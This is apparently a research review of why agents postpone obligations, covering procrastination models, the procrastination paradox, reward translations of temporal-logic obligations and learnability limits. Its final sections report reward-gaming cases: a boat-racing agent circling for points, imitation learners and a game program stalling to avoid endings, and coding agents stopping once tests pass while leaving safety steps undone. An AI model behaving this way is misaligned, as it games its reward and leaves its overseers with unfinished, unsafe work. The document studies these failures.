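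Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, shows how an observer can sometimes tell naive people from sophisticated ones. Adding another opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier. For example, suppose a task costs 6 on day 1 and 10 on day 2, and the person again counts later costs at half. Both types wait on day 1, because 10/2 is less than 6, and do the task on day 2. Now add a third day, when the task costs 16. The naive person still waits on day 1, waits again on day 2 because 16/2 is less than 10, and does the task on day 3. The sophisticated person foresees on day 1 that they would wait on day 2, so they do the task immediately, because 6 is less than 16/2.

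### Trust in successors

In the procrastination paradox, an agent expects some other agent to act, and need not expect to act later itself. The paradox involves an endless line of agents, numbered from 0, each with one chance to press a button. They all want someone to press it, but don't care who or when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

Each agent's proofs come from a theory, meaning a set of axioms from which a program can derive theorems. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose that each agent's theory proves that the next agent's theory is sound. Agent 0 can then reason as follows:

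1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 1 leaves it alone, it must have proved that a later agent will press.
3. Agent 1's theory is sound, so in that case a later agent will press.
4. Either way, someone after agent 0 will press the button.
5. Agent 0 has now proved that a later agent will press, so it leaves the button alone.

Every other agent can make the same argument about its own successor, so no agent presses the button. Each agent has proved something false, which means none of their theories is sound.

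*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports the theorem behind this story and credits it to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series of extensions of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, an agent can press the button at a step with one of these extra numbers, after every ordinary step has passed.

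The theories can prove something false without contradicting themselves. The agents can confirm that nobody pressed at step 0, step 1 or step 1,000,000, but "someone presses eventually" is a liveness property, so no finite number of such facts contradicts it.

#### Why agents would need this kind of trust

The paradox comes from attempts to design agents that can safely build their own replacements. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the "tiling agents" problem, in which an agent tries to ensure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that trusting a successor is harder than approving a single action because the agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, which leaves the first agent to check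 each conclusion.

Having every agent use the same theory would not solve the problem, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) notes that this also rules out a circle of theories in which each proves the next one consistent, since those proofs would combine into a proof, in the first theory, of its own consistency.

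Designers can instead give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Suppose agent 0 has a theory with ten levels of trust, agent 1 has one with nine, and so on. Agent 10 has no levels left to prove that its successor is sound, so it cannot use the argument above. If it has no other proof that someone later will press the button, it presses the button itself, so the delay ends when the levels of trust run out.

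The usual diagnosis is that the argument has an inductive step but no base case, so the chain is not well-founded. The argument reduces the claim about agent 0 to a claim about agent 1, then to one about agent 2, and so on, without ever reaching an agent that can be shown directly to press. If something forces the chain to end, such as a counter that each agent must reduce before passing it on, the last agent has to press.

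A well-founded chain is sufficient but not always necessary. *Self-referential theories* (2020) constructs true theories, each of which states that those below it in an order are true. When the order descends forever, the construction fails if the theories must also contain basic facts about computable ordinals, a kind of number used to measure orders. Without that requirement, it works for some orders that descend forever.

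#### How much trust an endless chain allows

Agents can rely on an endless chain if their goal is that something never happens. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs a chain of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", provided that a program can check whether the world still exists at any given time. If a theory proved "this never happens" and the event did happen, a finite calculation would reveal it, and the theory would also prove that it happened, which is a contradiction. A consistent theory therefore can't be wrong when it proves such a claim, though it can be wrong when it proves "this eventually happens", because no finite calculation refutes that.

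Łełyk and Walsh call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of a certain form. They note that such a theory never proves a false statement of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, …", where the dots stand for a condition that a program can check. "Some agent presses the button" has this form, because agent x presses when no y encodes a proof that a later agent will press. A 2-consistent theory can therefore prove that some agent presses only if one does.

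Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had earlier shown that no computer program can list an endless series of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. This follows from the button argument. With such a list, agent 0 could prove that someone presses the button, and its proof would have to be correct, but the same argument would stop every agent from pressing it. Such lists do exist for the weaker property of 1-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh study lists too complex for any program to produce, and find that whether such a series exists then depends on how one encodes the list.

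#### Replacing proofs with probabilities

The problem remains even if the agents use probabilities. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs are likely to output, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.

Let Bₙ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent n or a later agent presses. Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if Bₙ₊₁ equals 1. Suppose some Bₙ were below 1. Then Bₙ₊₁ would also be below 1, since it can't exceed Bₙ, which includes the same presses. Agent n would therefore have to press, making Bₙ equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every Bₙ must be 1.

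But once every Bₙ is 1, every agent is free to leave the button alone. If they all do, the oracle's answers are still consistent, since each Bₙ can be 1 simply because Bₙ₊₁ is 1. The oracle then assigns certainty to a press that never happens. The rules don't force this failure, because these agents, unlike the ones that rely on proofs, could also press the button without breaking any rule.

Discounting can prevent this. Suppose a press t steps away is worth 0.99ᵗ, so that a press now is worth 1. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99 to the agent, so it presses at once. As with the wine, discounting works against delay here because it shrinks the prize.

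#### Whether the infinite case matters

One objection to the paradox is that no real line of agents is infinite, and many methods of reasoning give strange answers about infinite situations. One reply is that a person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, so a theory of reasoning that doesn't reach this conclusion is incomplete. This seems to justify studying the paradox as a test of formal theories, but it doesn't show that a real system would delay forever.

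The objection is correct that a known end point prevents permanent delay. If there are a million agents, the last one has no successor and must press the button. But every earlier agent can prove that the last one will press it, so they all wait, which hardly helps anyone who needed it pressed sooner. The objection also hardly applies to delays caused by lost memory or replanning. The robot that reboots every 500 steps and the agent that always plans to act in 917 steps both fail without any infinite chain of proofs, and both could run on ordinary software.

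### Matching the cure to the cause

All four causes can produce the same log of past actions, but the agent's current plan differs in each. The robot that reboots has a date for decontamination, but its counter keeps returning to zero. The replanning agent postpones its date by one step at every step. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the plan is always to start work tomorrow. The agents with the button may have no date, only a proof that someone will press the button.

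| Cause | Does it need discounting? | What can end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses count of how long it has waited | No | A count that survives, or a fixed chance of acting at every step |
| The agent measures its loss afresh with each new plan | No | Holding to a plan until it acts, or measuring from the start and taking the earliest acceptable date |
| The agent's ranking of a day's options changes when the day arrives | Yes, but not with a single constant factor | Carrying earlier preferences forward; foresight can limit the delay |
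| Each agent relies on the next, without end | No | A chain of trust that must run out, or a benefit that shrinks with delay |

Fixing one cause can leave another in place. Better memory does not help an agent that replans at every step, and an agent that commits to its first plan still needs to remember how much of that plan it has completed. Foresight helps the person with the chore because they dislike a long delay, but it would not give the two-action agent any reason to act sooner, since that agent loses less reward the longer it waits.

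## Does a near-optimal score show that the obligation will be met?

So far the reward has been separate from the obligation and has favoured delay. A designer can instead reward the agent only for meeting the obligation. Discounting then favours acting early, as it did for the agents with the button. A later section covers a different design, which adds a reward for meeting the obligation to an existing reward.

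A near-optimal policy may never meet the obligation. Suppose a robot earns 1 when it reaches the decontamination station, which is 459 steps away. At γ = 0.99, going straight there is optimal and is worth 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099. Never setting out is worth 0, which is within 0.01 of the optimal value, so it is an ε-optimal policy for ε = 0.01, yet it reaches the station with probability 0. The same is true if the station is further away. A designer therefore can't tell whether the robot will ever decontaminate just from knowing that its policy is within 0.01 of optimal.

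### What makes a translation faithful

A designer who replaces an obligation with a reward wants the policies that score well to be the ones that meet the obligation. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) define two versions of this property. A translation preserves optimality if every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the highest possible chance of meeting the obligation. A robust translation also ensures that policies close to optimal for the reward have close to the highest possible chance of meeting the obligation. Each property has to hold for any transition probabilities, because nobody knows them when the designer writes the reward.

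A reward of 1 on arrival fails even the weaker test. Suppose the robot has two ways to reach the station. The slow way works with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, so it almost surely succeeds eventually. The fast way works in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the robot permanently. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.50 for the slow way and 0.59 for the fast way, so the optimal policy takes the fast way and fails with probability 0.4.

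Raising γ to 0.999 makes the slow way worth 0.91, and the optimal policy is then right. But if the slow way works with probability only 0.0001 per step, its value falls to 0.09 and the optimal policy is wrong again. For any γ the designer picks, some transition probabilities make the optimal policy wrong.

A more sophisticated reward would not solve this in general. Alur and colleagues prove that no optimality-preserving translation turns every LTL requirement into a discounted reward on the same MDP. This holds even for reward machines, whose finite memory lets the reward depend on the past. They also consider reductions that change the MDP, provided that a program can simulate the new MDP by running the original as a black box. Even then, no robust reduction to discounted reward exists for "always stay in these states" or "eventually reach one of these states".

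### Discounting by fulfilments instead of steps

For an obligation to do something infinitely often, an obvious reward is 1 each time the agent does it, discounted over time. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example where maximising this reward makes the agent less likely to meet the obligation. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state, where the agent earns the reward, at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25 and B is worth 100α. If α is 0.6, the agent chooses B and breaks the obligation with probability 0.4, although A would always meet it. It chooses B because the reward depends on how often it visits accepting states, while the obligation only requires that it never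 stop visiting them.

A more patient agent does no better here. B wins whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ), so raising γ makes the gamble attractive at slightly lower odds. (Voloshin and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 for every γ, but it only approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.)

Some obligations can be met in several ways, and an early approach gave each way its own reward function and trained the agent on one of them. Suppose a robot starts at the top left of a two-by-two grid. It must settle in the top right or the bottom left, and must never enter the bottom right. Each move takes it along its row or its column with equal probability, so it can always meet the obligation by moving once and then resting. But if it earns reward only for resting in the top right, it will move again after reaching the bottom left, with an even chance of entering the forbidden cell. Its probability x of success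 then satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, which gives 2/3. Rewarding it only for resting in the bottom left gives the same probability.

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) builds on a construction from their earlier work that avoids both problems. The construction adds a target state, where the run ends. Each accepting transition sends the agent to the target with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise has its normal effect. The agent's only aim is to reach the target. If it would take N accepting transitions in an endless run, it misses the target with probability ζᴺ. An agent that would keep taking accepting transitions forever therefore reaches the target with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are.

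For every ζ, a policy scores 1 exactly when it meets the obligation almost surely. If no policy can do that, ζ has to be close enough to 1 to ensure that an optimal policy is one that is most likely to meet the obligation. Suppose one route passes 30 accepting transitions and then hits a dead end, while another meets the obligation with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails without accepting at all. The first route never meets the obligation, yet it scores 1 − ζ³⁰, which is 0.96 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.26 at ζ = 0.99. The second scores 0.5 for every ζ, so an optimal agent takes it only if ζ is above about 0.977. Hahn and colleagues show that a sufficient value of ζ always exists, but it depends on the MDP, so a designer who doesn't know the MDP has to guess it.

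When ζ is close to 1, the agent waits a long time for its only reward, which makes learning slow. The 2020 paper therefore gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition until the run ends. The expected total is the same as in a run that never ends where the first accepting transition earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ², and so on. The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues follows the same rule, with γ in place of ζ. It discounts only when the agent visits an accepting state, so the time between visits does not reduce the value. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this value is the expected value of 1 − γᴺ, where N is the number of visits. In their example, A therefore scores 1 and B scores α, and the agent chooses A.

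### What a near-optimal score proves here

The guarantees for ζ and for eventual discounting apply to exactly optimal policies. Voloshin and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, the scaled score differs from the probability of meeting the obligation by at most ln(1/γ) times the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail.

For an obligation to act just once, that average is zero, because the automaton accepts only after the act. The score then equals the probability of success, so a policy with a near-optimal score also has a near-optimal probability of success. The robot 459 steps from the station scores 1 if it goes and 0 if it stays, and a policy within 0.01 of optimal has to get there at least 99% of the time. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result above, because eventual discounting uses a discount factor of 1 while the agent is waiting.

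For an obligation to act infinitely often, the bound can be useless. The table compares two rewards in the two-action example, both with γ = 0.99. One gives 1 for every b with ordinary discounting, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The other uses eventual discounting.

| Policy | Ordinary discounting | Eventual discounting | Probability of b infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| b at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
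| b 459 times, then a forever | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| b at every millionth step | About 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eventual discounting corrects the third row but not the second. An agent that chooses b 459 times and then never again is within 0.01 of optimal, yet it is certain to break the obligation. Raising γ only increases the number of times the agent must choose b before it can stop and still be within that margin.

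A policy without memory can also score near the optimum and fail. For example, a robot might be required to stay on its charger forever but follow a random, memoryless policy that makes it leave for good with probability 0.0001 at each step. This policy scores about 0.99 but almost surely violates the requirement.

The score does prove something weaker, which is that the agent is unlikely to fulfil the obligation only a few times. If a policy scores 0.99 at γ = 0.99, the expected value of 0.99ᴺ is 0.01, where N is the number of times the agent fulfils the obligation. The chance that N is 100 or less is then at most 0.01/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7%, since otherwise those runs alone would push the expected value above 0.01. A designer who needs a hundred decontaminations could reasonably be satisfied with that. But the score doesn't limit when they happen, because an agent that chooses b once every million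 steps still gets a perfect score.

This indifference to time can bring back indefinite postponement even at the exact optimum. In the two-action example, choosing a now and b later is worth as much as choosing b now, so a learner with correct value estimates gives both actions a value of 1. If it breaks every tie in favour of a, it never chooses b. One fix is to choose at random among tied actions, which almost surely produces infinitely many b's.

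### Average reward and the petrol station

Averaging reward over the long run also avoids discounting, but a designer can't simply reward the right transitions and maximise the average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows why with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road, the car can stay on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it can drive back.

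No plain reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current transition, can make every optimal policy meet this requirement, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A car that meets the requirement visits the station once and then stays on the road forever. Because a finite detour doesn't affect the long-run average reward, this car has the same average as one that never visits the station. If the first car is optimal, the second must be too, yet it breaks the requirement.

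A reward machine can express the requirement to make exactly one visit. It has three internal states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 in the others. Only a car that makes exactly one visit then has an average reward of 1. The same paper proves that such a translation exists for every ω-regular objective, provided the machine reads the MDP's states and actions. Alur and colleagues had shown that reading only the labels, such as "at the station", isn't enough.

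An agent can stay in a region where it could keep meeting the obligation forever, yet always postpone the required action, like the two-action agent that could always choose b and never does. Rewarding the agent for being in such a region is therefore not enough. The general construction instead picks out smaller regions with one prescribed action per state, and gives the maximum average reward only to runs that eventually commit to one of them.

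The theorem applies to exactly optimal policies, not near-optimal ones. A car that waits a million steps before its visit also has an average reward of 1, so the translation, like the original obligation, sets no deadline.

### Why practice alone can't settle the matter

An optimal policy is of little use to a designer unless the agent can find it. The usual standard for learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC algorithm takes a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs can be fixed in advance, and may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward.

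Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL requirement is PAC-learnable in this sense only if it is finitary, like a requirement with a fixed deadline. Their counterexample uses two MDPs. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a dead end with probability p, and either action otherwise leaves it where it is. The MDPs differ only in which action can reach the goal.

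An agent reaches the goal almost surely if it always takes the right action, and never if it always takes the wrong one. But until it has seen at least one exit from the starting state, it can only guess which MDP it is in. After N samples it has seen an exit with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To fail with probability at most δ, it needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p = 0.01, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every p.

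The proof extends this to every requirement that isn't finitary, using behaviours for which a later step could always change whether the requirement is met. For "eventually choose b", one such behaviour is an endless run of a's, since choosing b at any step would still meet the requirement. Yang and colleagues build the two MDPs around such a run, so that the agent repeats it until a rare transition determines whether it succeeds. Because the requirement sets no deadline for b, an agent can put b off at every step, and a learner can't know in advance how much practice it needs.

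They also tested existing learning algorithms on the two MDPs, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For every p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy eventually rose to 1, but this took more samples when p was smaller.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability requirements, which helps to explain why no robust reduction to discounted reward exists either. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a small change in transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly, but can make a large difference to whether an agent ever succeeds. In the two MDPs above, with p at one in a million and a reward of 1 on arrival, the right action is worth about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99 and the wrong one 0. Both are near-optimal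 at any ordinary tolerance, so a learner can meet the discounted standard without finding out which action succeeds almost surely and which never succeeds.

### What extra knowledge restores

These results assume that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues recover a PAC guarantee by also giving the learner the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed memoryless policy in a finite MDP, the agent eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. For that policy, T is the smallest number of steps within which the agent has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of such a set twice. After T steps, the agent has therefore probably settled into the behaviour it will continue forever. For the whole MDP, they take the largest T over all deterministic memoryless policies.

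Their algorithm builds a model of the MDP as it goes:

1. It treats every state–action pair it hasn't yet sampled often enough as if it led straight to success.
2. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model and follows it for T steps from the start. The optimism draws the agent towards whatever it hasn't tried.
3. It updates the model and repeats, until the policy can't reach any under-sampled pair within T steps.

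With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose probability of meeting the obligation is within 6ε of the best achievable. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The tolerance applies directly to the probability of meeting the obligation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on converting a score into a probability. To be within 0.01 of the best probability, a designer would set ε to about 0.0017.

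The designer has to know T, or at least an upper bound on it. In the two-action-lookalike MDPs of Yang and colleagues, T is about 4,600 steps for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. A designer who knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability can use a general upper bound from Perez and colleagues, but it grows very fast with the number of states. With a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 32,000 steps for three states and about a trillion for ten.

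Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, find almost exactly how many samples a learner needs for a recurrence obligation. Their learner can query a simulator for any state and action, and it needs on the order of 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do much better.

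B is an upper bound on the transient time, the expected number of steps before the agent reaches the states it will keep revisiting. If this takes a long time, small errors in the agent's estimates add up, and it needs more samples to work out where it will end up. For an obligation to reach a state once, the bound on the number of samples has only this term, B/ε².

The other term depends on p, a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities, and it doesn't shrink when the designer accepts a larger ε. Suppose a robot moves among a few rooms, and one of its two actions has a one-in-a-million chance per step of taking it through the decontamination room and back. The robot decontaminates infinitely often if it keeps taking this action, but never if it keeps taking the other. There is almost no wandering phase, so B is tiny, but the learner needs around a million samples to notice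 the difference between the actions. If it misses the rare transition, its estimate of the probability of success is wrong by 1.

With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 1,000,000, so precision accounts for most of the total. If p is one in a hundred million, the first term dominates. The same rate holds when the agent must also meet a second recurrence requirement with at least a given probability, such as returning to a charging station while it services other locations. Perez and colleagues' bound grows with 1/ε⁴, but their learner has the harder task of exploring from the starting state without a simulator to query.

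A learner without such knowledge can still guess. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) run a PAC algorithm in stages. At stage k, they assume that the smallest non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and they set both the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. This assumption may be false in the early stages, but it eventually becomes true and stays true. The tolerance also eventually falls below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policy and the next best, after which a near-optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

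For example, if the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the gap is 0.0001, the guess is right from stage 10 and the tolerance is small enough from stage 14. The chance of any failure from stage 14 onwards is at most 1/8,192. But these two numbers are used only in the proof. The learner is not given them, which is why it has to guess. With probability 1 it will eventually produce only optimal policies, but it cannot detect when it has reached that point. This is an "eventually always" guarantee, written F G in LTL, and like the obligation itself it has no deadline.

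The 2024 average-reward paper gives a similar guarantee for all ω-regular objectives. Its method solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, and the value of the learned policies converges to the optimum. For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues prove the stronger result that the policies themselves are all optimal after some finite stage. Yang and colleagues mention another option, in which an algorithm stops after a set time and returns its policy with whatever tolerance it has proved. That tolerance is correct, but it may be 1, which any policy satisfies.

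### Reading a probability off the score

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) use a policy's score to derive a lower bound on its probability of success in tasks with a finite horizon. Their reward measures how comfortably a run satisfies the task, and this measure is positive if the run satisfies it with room to spare and negative if the run violates it. They arrange the rewards so that a run's total equals a quantity U minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. U is never positive on a run that violates the task. If U\* is the largest value of U on any run, the average of U is at most U\* times the probability of success, so the probability of success is at least the average of U divided by U\*.

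If U\* is 10 and a policy averages 9, it succeeds at least 90% of the time. This lower bound can be far below the true probability. A policy that always succeeds with U = 5 gets a bound of only 50%. Another policy that reaches U = 10 in 80% of runs and otherwise narrowly fails, with U just below 0, averages about 8. It scores higher than the first policy but succeeds less often, so in a random environment the highest-scoring policy may not be the most reliable, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge.

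They prove that every policy with the highest expected return succeeds almost surely if nothing is random except the starting state and every starting state allows a run with positive U. If there is also only one starting state, a policy within ε of the highest expected return succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε/U\*.

Dividing by U\* solves the problem with the robot 459 steps from its station. The best possible return there was 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.0099, so a tolerance of 0.01 accepted even a policy of never setting out. If the designer instead requires 90% of the best return, that policy fails. No run can return more than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, so a policy that averages 90% of this must reach the station at least 90% of the time.

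A high raw score also means that the agent will probably arrive. If the reward for arrival is 1, a run is worth at most 1, and a run that never arrives is worth 0, so the probability of arrival is at least the discounted value. A policy worth 0.9 at γ = 0.99 therefore arrives with probability at least 0.9. It arrives within a hundred steps with probability at least 0.84, because later arrivals are worth too little to produce such a high average.

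A designer can check such a score without knowing any transition probabilities. Stopping each test run after 1,000 steps changes the value by less than 0.0001. By a standard inequality that Perez and colleagues also use, about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A low score doesn't prove that the obligation will be missed, since a robot that always arrives at step 1,000 never fails but scores only 0.00004.

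## What have trained agents been seen to do?

The best-known agents that never finished a task got more reward by carrying on or by avoiding an ending. Nobody had required them to finish, so they were not putting off an obligation until meeting it would lose them less reward.

### Paid to stay in play

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

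DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. It says this reward made going in circles the optimal policy. OpenAI's scores show that circling earned more than the normal route, but they don't establish that it was optimal. On either account, a better learner would have been no more likely to finish the race.

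Clark and Amodei suggested that such an agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to complete the course. But *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that some imitation learners also earn reward for every step they stay in play. In the methods it studies, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. It is commonly −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and it stops when the episode ends.

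Their example has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight from one to the next, while the imitator goes back to the start once before finishing. An ideal discriminator then gives these rewards (with logarithms to base 10):

- Start to midpoint makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the imitator's, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.30.
- Midpoint to goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 0.48.
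- The expert never goes from the midpoint back to the start, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.

At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the route with one detour is worth 1.06. If the rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would be worth 15.1. The detour is worthwhile unless γ is below about 0.73. In practice the discriminator changes as the agent learns, so the rewards would change too, but the example shows how an agent trained to imitate an expert who completes the task can be rewarded for not completing it.

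Kostrikov and colleagues tested the problem on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People first demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the reward above, the agent "completely fails" to recover the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. Their correction treats the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever, and learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. The discriminator can then reward the agent for finishing, as the experts do. The corrected agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

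This suggests that the demonstrations were good enough and the reward was at fault. However, the test measured only whether the arm completed its task, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were due to stalling.

They also tested an agent on Hopper, a simulated robot task that rewards survival, using an untrained discriminator that gave every move a D of 0.5. The agent earned the same positive reward at every step, so it could gain only by making the episode last longer. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. Another common reward, log D, is never positive and creates the opposite problem, because an agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode early.

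Designers can also try to make an agent indifferent to how long an episode lasts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in simple grid worlds, where agents could press buttons that extended the game. The reward encouraged agents to choose each available length with equal probability, and the trained agents came close to this while still performing near-optimally at their task. This removes the agent's reason to prolong the game but doesn't make it finish promptly, since it is about as likely to choose a long game as a short one.

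### Pausing before a loss

An agent may also put off an ending because the ending is bad. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. It first searches a short recording of a person playing for values in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the level number. It then tries sequences of button presses in an emulator and picks those that raise these values.

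The program was very bad at Tetris. It stacked pieces carelessly, perhaps because placing a piece earns a few points, and never cleared a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and did not resume.

In Bubble Bobble, where the player traps monsters in bubbles, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. It kept generating possible continuations until one scored well, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that the program probably scored a paused game as modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept going up.

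The two pauses resemble the replanning problem in the section on permanent delay. The program chooses again each time, and pausing rates better than any continuation it has found. In Bubble Bobble it later found a better continuation, so the pause ended. In Tetris every continuation soon lost the game, so none rated better than staying paused, though the recording alone can't prove that the program would never have resumed. Murphy's program searches for good moves as it plays rather than following a trained policy, so its pauses are weaker evidence about trained agents than the boat or the robot arm.

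### What an obligation would change

The boat is allowed to circle forever, and doing so can be exactly optimal. The two-action agent's obligation forbids the corresponding policy, "always a", although permitted policies can get arbitrarily close to it.

Hahn and colleagues propose giving the boat such an obligation, so that its points for hitting targets would count only if it eventually finished the race. This rules out circling forever, but it can again leave the boat with no best policy. Suppose that circling earns the boat 1 per step, that it can finish in one step at any time, and that it earns nothing afterwards. Finishing then loses the boat as much reward as the two-action agent loses by switching to b for good, so at γ = 0.99 it has to circle for the same 917 steps to score within 0.01 of the bound. During those steps it behaves exactly like a boat that will never finish.

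None of these historical cases involved an outside obligation, so they don't confirm that trained agents postpone obligations as the theory predicts. They do show that learning and search can find a reward for not finishing, even when the designer hadn't noticed it.

### Steps that language-model agents leave undone

Language-model agents often have required steps to complete alongside their main task. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had finished working and passed the functional tests. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left a required safety step undone and 30% included a forbidden action, according to labels assigned by another language model. In one run with a different model, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a web application and stopped once the functional tests passed. It had not made the server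 reject expired sessions, so an old login could still work after it should have expired.

Feng and colleagues then tried reminding an agent when it first attempted to stop. Without a reminder, the agent passed both the functional and the safety tests on 6.5% of 186 tasks. A general request to recheck for safety problems raised this to 8.1%. When a model trained to spot missing steps named them for the agent, the figure rose to 15.1%. Of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe, 16 became safe.

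In those 16 cases the agent could do what was needed once it had specific guidance. The general reminder helped much less, which suggests that the agent often hadn't noticed the missing steps, though there could be other explanations. The experiment also doesn't test for postponement, because an agent that tries to end its run is not putting off a step until later.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) comes closer by testing prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right time. Eight language models went through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. At each step, the model chose an everyday activity and any deferred tasks it thought were due. It could also check a clock, email and other sources for information it would not otherwise see.

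The score combined how many due tasks an agent carried out with how often it acted wrongly. The best set-up, in which agents could turn on periodic reminders to check for changes, averaged 65.1% across the eight models. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to GPT-5.4, but the detailed results give that model 79.1%.) Even in this set-up, agents carried out only half of the tasks they had to remember from an earlier day. They carried out 10% of those whose cue appeared only if they checked a source other than the clock.

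More frequent automatic reminders, one every 30 minutes, raised the success rate on tasks with hidden cues from 10% to 15.8%, but they also raised the number of false alarms across all the models from 178 to 489. Liu and Gabriel count late completions as errors, but an agent in their test had no incentive to be late, because it could carry out a due task without giving up its everyday activity.

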